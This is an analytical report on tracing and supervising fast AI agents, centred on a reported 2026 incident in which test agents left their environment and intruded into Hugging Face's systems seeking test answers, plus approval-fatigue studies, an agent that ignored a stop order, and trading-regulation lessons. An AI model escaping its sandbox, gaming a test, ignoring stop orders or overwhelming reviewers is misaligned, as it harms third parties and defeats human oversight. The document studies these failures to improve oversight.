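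The hiring agent's logs will not be mandatory until December 2027, because the postponement of the high-risk duties also covers logging. The postponement took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had unusually detailed records of the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, but it did not learn who was responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking abilities. Agents running on those models left the test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, apparently looking for the test answers.

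- 9 to 13 July: The agents carried out about 17,600 actions that Hugging Face later managed to recover, an average of 163 an hour. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's timeline.
- 16 July: Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public. The company attributed it to an autonomous agent system, but did not know whose. It had also gone to law enforcement.
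- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.
- 19 July: A monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity in the company's research systems. OpenAI saw no connection with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face again, and this time the two companies compared evidence.
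- 21 July: OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible.

By 16 July, Hugging Face could describe much of what the intruder had done, including which credentials the intruder had touched. It had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events within hours. But the actions had come from many short-lived computing environments, and Hugging Face could not tell whether the model behind them was a commercial service or one that somebody had downloaded. A commercial provider would have logs, but with a downloaded model there might be nobody to ask. The later reconstruction relied on logs that the agents had left on a third party's system, which Hugging Face retrieved while stopping the intrusion.

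Three matches linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found, because it knew an intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's evidence included the name of an OpenAI server. Both companies had also found the same account on another firm's service, where the agents had been storing files.

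The credentials alone would not have settled the matter, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials openly available on the internet, where others could have found them too. OpenAI treated the match only as a sign that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. All three matches together are much harder to explain as coincidence. Each company held half of the information needed to make them, so neither could have done it alone.

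This established thin identity, because all the agents worked for OpenAI. Thick identity was harder to establish because the intrusion involved two models and many agents in separate test runs, which exchanged messages and reused one another's findings. Until a few days before the intrusion began, many of OpenAI's research workloads had also shared a single credential for an internal service. OpenAI could still work out that an experimental model had done most of the damage and, in many cases, which model had taken a particular step.

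By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads that used the experimental model's family, and six days later it found and shut down one more version. It did not try to single out the instances responsible. This was probably sensible, since a new copy of the same model would have had the same tendencies, and removing only the copies that had reached Hugging Face would have achieved little.

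### The cost of five days without a name

Between 16 and 21 July, Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion without knowing what kind of intruder was responsible. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim's decisions about notifying clients, insurers and the police depend on whether the intruder was a criminal group, a foreign state or a laboratory running a test. The law may require the victim to notify people before it knows which of these was responsible.

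A wrong guess about the model's origin could have been worse than no guess. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For five days nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out a Chinese origin, and a government that acted on that mistaken suspicion would have had trouble reversing its action.

The trail also passed through accounts held by innocent people. OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that its agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying the services' owners. The agents had used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. An investigator who followed the trail from Hugging Face could have reached the holders of these accounts long before reaching OpenAI.

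Even with both companies cooperating, Hugging Face had to correct one of the intermediate links. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents had operated from a program hosted on the platform of Modal, a hosting company. Two days after publishing its timeline, Hugging Face changed the text to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal itself. The program belonged to a Modal customer, who had left it unsecured.

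### If OpenAI had not come forward

The security company Vectra AI argues that the case closed only because OpenAI came forward. Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its public persona or the methods it reuses, but here they had neither.

That may be slightly too strong. Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, which could eventually have led it to the right company. OpenAI's report does not reveal when Hugging Face noticed the name or understood what it meant. The name was also only a lead, because an outsider might have broken into the server and used it as cover. But the police could have followed it up by demanding records from OpenAI and the services in between. My best guess is that a determined investigation would trace the act to its source in weeks or months.

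 OpenAI's report gives some reason for caution about even that, because the company's own discovery depended partly on luck.

The alert of 19 July concerned agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, which by the company's account played no part in the intrusion at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert would not have gone off. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, published on the day of the announcement, questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. The technical report partly answers this, since OpenAI's own tool raised the alert and its staff found the credentials, but Hugging Face confirmed what the credentials were.

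There is better evidence about what happens when a victim notices nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not detected anything, so they had no investigation that could have led to Anthropic. If Anthropic had not searched its own logs, probably nobody would have discovered the acts or traced them to its models.

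Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta and Google have made similar disclosures about their models. Both are large companies with records to search and reputations to protect. Someone who runs a downloaded model on rented computers and wants the break-in to succeed has no reason to disclose it.

An operator that comes forward also supplies most of the evidence about its own intentions. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official quoted by Tucker, sees no indication that the companies directed their agents to enter anyone's network. Outsiders can check this only if they can see the instructions and test records. OpenAI brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour, and Anthropic was in talks with METR about a similar review. In both cases, the company had to agree to open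 its records.

### Why tracing often succeeds

Investigators do catch people who hide behind software. US authorities brought a case against the San Diego broker despite its alleged disguises.

An investigator can follow more than one chain. The reseller has to advertise its 34 tickets and collect the money, so the concert site could also start from the resale listings and work towards the seller. Suppose this route is also 77% reliable and is independent of the route through the logins. The chance that both fail is then about 5%. If both lead to the same name, the chance of a mistake is smaller still, because two unrelated errors would have to point to the same innocent person. The three matches between OpenAI and Hugging Face were convincing for the same reason.

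Tracing is also easier within one organisation. On 27 June, before the intrusion, OpenAI's staff investigated an alert and connected the activity to the same kind of security test that later led agents to Hugging Face. They knew whose agents these were and what they were working on, so attribution had succeeded, but the on-call staff decided they did not need to stop the test.

In July, tracing an act across two companies took a day once OpenAI began investigating. Both companies had kept detailed records and were already searching them. Hugging Face had published its disclosure, so OpenAI knew of an incident that might match its findings, and the two companies were already in contact. Most importantly, OpenAI was willing to look for an answer that was likely to embarrass it.

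The reseller's records would match the concert site's just as well, with the same ten logins and the same 40 seats in the same two minutes. But the reseller does not intend to call, and the site does not know the reseller exists.

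## What happens to human oversight when agents act faster than people can review?

An agent's action is much easier to trace if somebody was supervising the agent at the time. A supervisor can approve each action beforehand, watch the agent live with the power to stop it, or review what it did afterwards. Speed causes a different problem in each case.

Suppose the hiring agent screens 600 applications in ten minutes and rejects 480, many of them from single parents who could not come within two days. A personnel officer who spends three minutes on each rejection needs 24 hours, or three working days, to approve them all. If she watches live, she has to spot the pattern while the agent sends 48 rejections a minute. If she reviews the decisions the next morning, the applicants will already have their rejections.

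### Approving each act beforehand

An agent that needs approval must wait for it. When the agent makes requests faster than the reviewer can read them, the reviewer must either keep it waiting or approve requests without reading them properly. There is good evidence that people often do the latter.

The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask users to approve its actions by default. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline in attention known as approval fatigue.

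Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, so they may have been less careful than usual. But Anthropic's data on real use also suggest that people approve commands without much scrutiny. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because most commands are harmless. Stronger evidence is that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before starting work. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them.

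Reviewers did better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They spent 142 seconds on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Conditions were favourable, with a short session, plain-language descriptions and plenty of overreach to find. Some of the overreach they allowed was trivial, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but about a third of these reviewers let the agent read private messages.

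Many approval requests are hard to judge even when the reviewer has plenty of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, agents are also designed to look for another way after a refusal, which can lead to another request.

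Asking a person to approve more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that the safest policy is to send her only some of the agent's actions. This result comes from a model, not from observing people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

### Deferring to the machine

A reviewer who reads every request may still trust the agent too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. Good advice corrected a mistake in 29 cases, but wrong advice led the experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38, or about 7% of the total. Under time pressure, wrong advice did not replace correct judgements more often, but the resulting errors were larger.

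Training seems to reduce automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found it in 9.0% of cases among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were also less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

These rates are far below the 86% of Anthropic's testers who approved a dangerous command. One reason may be that the medical experts and the cadets made their own judgement before they saw the AI's. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people agree more readily with an AI system when they see its answer first. Someone who approves an agent's actions always sees the agent's choice first, so the medical and military experiments probably understate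 the problem.

Mitchell and her co-authors also argue that people who leave work to an agent lose the skills they need to check it, so oversight gets worse over time. Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, since the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Most of the evidence Mitchell and her co-authors cite comes from other kinds of automation and from AI tools in general, so it is less certain how quickly supervisors of agents lose their skills.

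### Watching live

A live supervisor lets the agent act without asking and steps in when something looks wrong. The harm done by then is roughly:

harm before the stop = rate of action × (time to notice + time to halt)

If the personnel officer notices the pattern after four minutes and needs another minute to stop the agent, the agent will have rejected 240 people. An instant stop button would have saved 48 of them from rejection, and noticing the pattern three minutes earlier would have saved 144. In cases like this, noticing the problem sooner helps more than having a faster button. The formula also assumes that harm builds up steadily. If an agent deletes a company's only copy of a database, a single act causes all the harm, and live supervision doesn't help.

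An agent can take hundreds of actions before a supervisor can stop it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state, that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations. The AI did 80–90% of the work. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) At two requests a second, an agent makes 600 requests in the five minutes a supervisor might take to notice and stop it. Anthropic took ten days to establish the full extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as it identified them.

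The agent may also ignore an order to stop. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. A written instruction is only one more input to the model, so a dependable stop control has to work from outside, by ending the program or cutting off its access. EU rules require trading firms to have a similar control, called a kill function, for their algorithms. Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that started them has shut down, so Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails.

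Many users move from approving to watching as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to over 40% by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring.

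Users probably do monitor their agents, but mostly to get the work done. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These figures don't show that users would notice a broken rule. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and I doubt that many people watch closely for that long.

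### Reviewing afterwards

People can review an agent's log after it has acted, but a fast agent produces a lot to read. At one minute per action, reading the 17,600 actions from the Hugging Face intrusion would take 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face grouped the actions into 6,280 clusters. Reading those at one minute per cluster would still take 105 hours.

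Three people reading around the clock could have kept up with the 163 actions an hour those agents took. A company could afford that many reviewers for one agent it already suspects of breaking rules, but it could hardly afford them for every agent it runs.

The usual solution is to read a random sample. If ten of the 17,600 actions are breaches and the reviewer reads 2% of the log, she has a 98% chance of missing any particular breach and about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of missing all ten.

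| Share of the log she reads | Actions | Time at one minute each | Chance of seeing at least one of ten breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 352 | 6 hours | 18% |
| 10% | 1,760 | 29 hours | 65% |
| 26% | 4,576 | 76 hours | 95% |
| 100% | 17,600 | 293 hours | 100% |

These figures assume that she recognises every breach she reads. If she recognises only half, her chance with a 2% sample falls to about 10%.

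Sampling is much better at detecting frequent breaches than at finding a single serious one. A 2% sample of a log that contains 100 breaches has an 87% chance of including at least one, but the same sample would miss a single breach 98% of the time. A reviewer who knows which kinds of action are dangerous should read all of those and sample the rest.

A company may want to stop reviewing an agent that has made no mistakes so far. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on measuring the time AI saves, gives a rule for how much evidence the company needs first. If an agent makes errors at a rate q, the chance that n reviews in a row find nothing is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops to about 5% when n reaches 3/q. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 clean reviews, and to claim that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

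In the paper's own test, an AI system drafted 140 briefs without an error, which showed only that its error rate was probably below 2.1%. An agent with a 2.1% error rate could still make about 370 errors in 17,600 actions. The reviews must also cover the same kind of task that the agent will perform, and the company should presumably repeat them when it changes the model.

### What the AI Act asks of supervisors

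Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, and to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. The Act also calls for them to stay alert to automation bias.

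Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it if necessary. Article 26(5) requires the monitoring to be done "on the basis of the instructions for use" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt call it naive of Article 14 to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and that somebody can halt the agent or undo what it did. An automatic kill switch works only if somebody has specified in advance what should trigger it, and nobody at the employer foresaw that a calendar company would shorten its booking window. A rollback needs a safe state to return to. When the personnel officer stops the agent after five minutes, 240 people already have rejections in their inboxes.

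The objection that people can't follow what an agent does seems weaker to me than the objection that they can't undo it, since no design can make every act reversible. Article 14 tells providers how to design their systems, so if nobody can follow an agent at full speed, one could read the article as requiring the provider to slow it down or build in pauses. But the article asks providers to enable such oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue that slowing the agent down would defeat its purpose.

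The critics also see a gap between the two articles. The provider must build in oversight measures or specify them for the deployer, but the critics argue that the deployer has no clear duty to carry them out, because Article 26(5) requires only passive observation and suspension. Article 26(3) gives some support to a stricter reading. It preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that the drafters expected deployers to implement them. A court may have to settle this.

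Neither article specifies how many bad decisions a supervisor must catch. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the information needed to understand the situation, the authority to act and procedures to follow. An employer can give its personnel officer authority and a stop button but still leave her only ten minutes to understand 480 rejections. Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into reviewers' normal workload and measuring how many they catch. A regulator could ask for the results, which would be much better evidence of effective oversight than a job description.

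### Approving only what matters

The most common answer to reviewer fatigue is to require approval only for consequential or irreversible actions. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to a log of 17,600 actions, a reviewer would have to check about 141. At one minute each, that would take less than two and a half hours, compared with 293 hours for the whole log.

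*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms have independently adopted versions of this approach, in which the agent pauses before a consequential act and continues only after a person makes an explicit, recorded decision. On Amazon's platform, the reviewer can also change the proposed action's details. The people behind the espionage campaign worked similarly, making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

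It is hard to decide which actions need approval. Anthropic's 0.8% is an estimate by its own model, which judged each action in isolation, but a series of harmless-looking actions can add up to a breach, as the reseller's ten orders did. Leaving the choice to users also looks unpromising. One group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the overreach when asked. They blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than people who were asked to approve every action.

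People also make mistakes when there is little to approve. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much reason to be tired. The approval requests therefore have to improve as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests, for example, showing whether an action can be undone. Reid and colleagues would also set a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceeded it, the company would have to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers.

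Requiring human approval reduces how much an agent gets done. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the automated check than it did under the old default. The company also says that business customers who adopted the check produce about 25% more code changes, although these customers may have been more productive to begin with. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions should reduce output far less than requiring it for everything, though an agent that reaches such an action at midnight may have to wait until morning.

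### Rate caps

A rate cap limits how many actions an agent can take in a given time. If the employer caps its agent at 60 applications an hour, the 600 applications take ten hours instead of ten minutes, and the agent rejects 48 people an hour instead of 48 a minute. If the officer still needs five minutes to notice what the agent is doing and stop it, only four people receive a rejection by then, compared with 240 without the cap. The results arrive about a night later, which hardly matters in hiring.

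This works only if the time she needs to notice does not depend on the agent's speed. The uncapped agent produces 192 rejections in four minutes, and the capped agent takes four hours. If she has to see all 192 before the pattern becomes clear, the cap prevents only the rejections that would have gone out while she was stopping the agent, about 47. Caps are most useful when an alarm goes off after a fixed time or when a single bad act is obvious.

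Capping an agent's speed removes much of its value when speed is the reason for using it. A slow ticket agent is useless to its owner if the floor seats sell out before it can buy them. A platform can impose its own cap, but it usually has to do so per account, so the reseller with ten accounts can act at up to ten times the limit.

### Steps that can be undone

A deployer can also make more acts reversible by delaying their effect. The hiring agent could decide at full speed but hold its rejections for a day before sending them. The officer could then find the pattern the next morning and cancel all 480 without reading every rejection or watching the agent work. But every applicant waits a day longer for an answer, and the employer may lose a good candidate to a faster competitor.

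Some actions take effect immediately and cannot be undone. Once an agent has read somebody's private messages or sent data to another company, a rollback cannot make the information private again. Such actions need approval beforehand, or the agent should not have the access required to take them.

The concert site could block ticket transfers until two days before the show. Its staff would then have weeks to do the 83 hours of checking, and could cancel the reseller's orders before a stranger had paid for and received the seats. Resellers could still take money for tickets they had not yet handed over, though buyers would probably be more wary. Ordinary fans would have to wait too, including those who only want to give a spare ticket to a friend.

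## What did regulators learn from trading programs that outpace people?

Financial regulators have the longest record of enforcing rules against software that nobody can supervise live. Trading programs have been too fast for people to follow for well over a decade, and a stock exchange can't hold back trades for weeks to check them, as a concert site can with ticket transfers. Two of the regulators' best-known cases involved delays at different stages. At Knight Capital in 2012, everyone could find out whose program was malfunctioning, but the company took 45 minutes to stop it. After the flash crash of 2010, prices recovered within minutes, but almost five years passed before anyone was arrested.

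### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router was a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July 2012, Knight installed code for a new type of order on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new type of order switched it on. Knight had since moved the code that counted the shares the function had already bought or sold, so the function kept trading after an order was complete.

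*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reports that Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades within about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the router ran. Other investors were affected too. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

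From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the trades came from because the account collected them from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

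In the hiring example, most of the personnel officer's delay came before she noticed the problem. Knight's staff noticed theirs almost at once, but the router stayed connected to the market while they looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made things worse by starting the old function on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

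A simple automatic limit would have worked much better. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have triggered within about a second. That limit may have been too tight for a firm of Knight's size, but even a stop at $100 million would have triggered in under a minute. The SEC also points out that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check that, like the limit, does not require anyone to understand what has gone wrong.

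Knight was already subject to a rule that required such limits. It had to comply from July 2011 with the 2010 market access rule, which makes brokers control the risks of the orders they send to exchanges. Knight's compliance department concluded that the firm's controls were sufficient, but in its review it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. The chief executive then signed a defective certificate without noticing the error. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

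### The flash crash, 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by more than 700 points and then rebounded sharply. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published preliminary findings twelve days later (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*). The final report, dated 30 September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), described how a mutual fund company had set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion.

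On 21 April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in west London. The CFTC (2015) accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders he intended to cancel. It alleged that he had modified an ordinary trading program to do this automatically and had run it for more than two hours immediately before the crash. According to Fortune (2015), this was the first time US regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

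Difficulty identifying the trader probably did not cause the delay. The futures contracts traded on only one exchange, and WNYC's *Trader Charged in Connection with Market 'Flash Crash'* reports that, according to the criminal complaint, an exchange official had already questioned some of Sarao's trades a few weeks after the crash. It apparently took much longer to recognise that his orders were manipulative and to connect them with the crash on 6 May. In the meantime, he allegedly kept using the program, on more than 400 trading days in all.

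### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) sets the main EU standards for investment firms that trade by algorithm. It supplements MiFID II, the EU's law on financial markets. Before a program places its first order, the firm must test it away from the live market, and somebody designated by senior management must authorise its use. The firm must also record who made each later change and who approved it. It must set limits in advance on the number and value of the program's orders, the positions the program can build up and the number of markets it can use. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems can cope with twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

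While the program runs, software checks each order before it leaves the firm. Under the US market access rule, these pre-trade checks must be designed to block duplicate orders, orders with an implausible price or size, and orders that would take a customer or the broker over a financial limit. The checks run as fast as the program, so people don't have to keep up with it.

An EU firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders if something still goes wrong. Compliance staff must be able to use it themselves or have constant contact with somebody who can. But a kill function cannot reverse completed trades. At Knight, one would have helped only if somebody had also stopped the router from sending new orders.

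The same article requires the firm to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Otherwise the firm would have to stop everything to stop one faulty program, much as OpenAI shut down a whole model family after the Hugging Face intrusion.

Finally, to reconstruct events across several firms, investigators need the firms' clocks to agree. An SEC proposal of November 2026 would require most clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Clocks used only for manual orders could be off by a second. At the rate of Knight's router, a firm could make about 75 trades in 50 milliseconds, so investigators could not always tell which of two firms acted first.

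| Rule | Problem it addresses | At Knight | Against Sarao |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval | Speed | A second technician could have found the missed server | Little use, since the program did what he wanted |
| Pre-trade checks | Speed | Could have stopped the router within seconds | Limited use, unless his orders were over a size limit |
| Kill function | Speed | Could have cancelled orders that had not yet traded | No use until somebody recognised the breach |
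| Order identifiers and synchronised clocks | Attribution | Little use, since the exchanges knew the broker | Could show who placed and cancelled each order, and when |

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The most ambitious of these records is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks every order in US shares and listed options. The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the flash crash, and adopted the rule in 2012. The exchanges reported that it was fully working in July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

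The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) explains why regulators wanted the audit trail. Their older system for requesting records from brokers covers only completed trades, but evidence of spoofing lies mainly in cancelled orders. Combining records from different markets was also slow and prone to error. Brokers and exchanges now report when they receive, forward, change, cancel or execute an order, and the system links these reports under one identifier. But the audit trail doesn't cover futures, so it would not have recorded the spoof orders Sarao admitted placing.

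It is also expensive. In 2016, the SEC expected it to cost $55.8 million a year and to process about 14.6 trillion records. It processed 154 trillion events in 2024, and its 2025 budget was over $248 million. The exchanges have since reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million.

The system no longer contains customers' names and addresses. The SEC let the exchanges remove personal data in stages from 2020, partly because of privacy concerns. CEI, a free-market think tank, argues that the audit trail still threatens Americans' rights. Regulators can use a code to follow one customer across several brokers, but must ask a broker who the customer is. This is a reasonable compromise, because an investigator can find suspicious trading without seeing everybody's name. The codes would not have exposed the ticket reseller, however, because each of the ten customers would have had a different one.

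In November 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 613, which created the consolidated audit trail (Newsroom America, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2026). The dispute is mainly over who runs the system and who pays for it. The SEC would run it in place of the exchanges, with money from Congress, and firms would continue to report substantially the same data. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. FINRA (2026), the industry body that oversees US brokers, considers such a trail essential and wants it to cover trading in all venues.

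### How far the comparison holds

Rules for software are unusually easy to enforce in trading. Licensed firms place the orders, and the SEC deals with only 29 exchanges and associations, which all report in a standard format. Many forbidden acts can be defined by a price, a quantity or a limit. An AI agent, by contrast, can belong to anyone and act on almost any website. Its actions have no common format, and whether one of them breaks a rule often depends on the circumstances.

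The most important difference may be that AI agents lack licensed intermediaries. An EU firm that lets clients trade directly under its own code remains responsible for their trading, and it must know enough about their intentions, finances and trustworthiness to decide whether to give them access. A hosted gateway similarly stands between its customers and the model providers, but it generally has no comparable duty. Lawmakers could impose one, though it would not cover people who run a downloaded model on their own computers.

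A consolidated record would be even harder to recreate for AI agents. The Consolidated Audit Trail took 14 years in a market where one regulator could order everyone to report. A ticket site, a recruiter and a social network record different things and answer to different authorities, so a shared record would probably have to start with a single industry. Registries of agents, which a later section discusses, would record who is behind an agent but not everything it does.

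Pre-trade checks transfer best, because a deployer can add them without anyone else's cooperation. Suppose the employer had set its hiring agent to pause after 50 rejections until someone reviewed them. At 48 rejections a minute, the agent would have stopped after just over a minute, even though the limit has nothing to do with single parents. The personnel officer might still miss the pattern, but she would have 50 decisions to examine instead of 480, and the other 430 applicants would not yet have been rejected.

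Pre-trade checks are harder for a platform to apply than for a broker. The concert site's four-ticket limit is already a kind of pre-trade check, and it works at any speed. But the market access rule requires a broker to add up each customer's orders. To do the same, the site would have to know that one buyer was using all ten accounts. Without that knowledge, a check meant to solve the speed problem can fail because of attribution.

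Brokers and deployers of AI agents also have different incentives. Knight's mistake cost it about 38 times as much as the penalties it paid, so any broker that read about the case had a good reason to install better limits, whatever the SEC did. The employer loses very little when its agent wrongly rejects applicants, and the reseller makes money from every ticket over the limit. For such deployers, most of the motivation to comply has to come from the threat of enforcement.

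### What financial regulators say about AI agents

The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, has begun to apply its trading rules to AI. On 26 February, it published a non-binding briefing for national supervisors that deals mainly with conventional algorithmic trading but also covers AI (ESMA, 2026). The law firm Macfarlanes notes that neither MiFID II nor the 2016 standards mentions AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider how AI influences their trading algorithms in their annual self-assessments.

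ESMA also interprets algorithmic trading broadly. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic even when people intervene, as long as an algorithm determines any detail of the order other than where to send it. An investment firm whose AI agent chooses the price of an order would presumably have to follow the rules on testing, pre-trade checks and kill functions, even if a trader approved every order. It makes sense not to exempt a firm because a person approves the orders, since people readily approve what an agent proposes.

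US bank regulators have taken the opposite approach. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies revised their main guidance on the risks of the models that banks use. According to *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, the revision explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves them to banks' general risk management. FINRA, by contrast, has issued guidance on agents for 2026. The same paper mentions that two researchers, Rashie and Rashi, have translated the market access rule and other financial regulations into conditions that a proof checker can test an agent's actions against.

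A US broker that lets an AI agent send orders to an exchange must still check each one first, because the market access rule applies to every order, whether a person or a program chose it. A bank that lets a similar agent decide who gets a loan must still obey credit law, but because of the exclusion, the regulators' main guidance on model risk does not tell it how to control the agent.

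## Why can a complete record still leave a breach hidden?

Slowing an agent down gives a reviewer more time, but some breaches are hard to find even with unlimited time and every log, including those that other companies hold. The reviewer may find only lawful entries, or an explanation that leaves out what mattered.

### Lawful steps that add up to a breach

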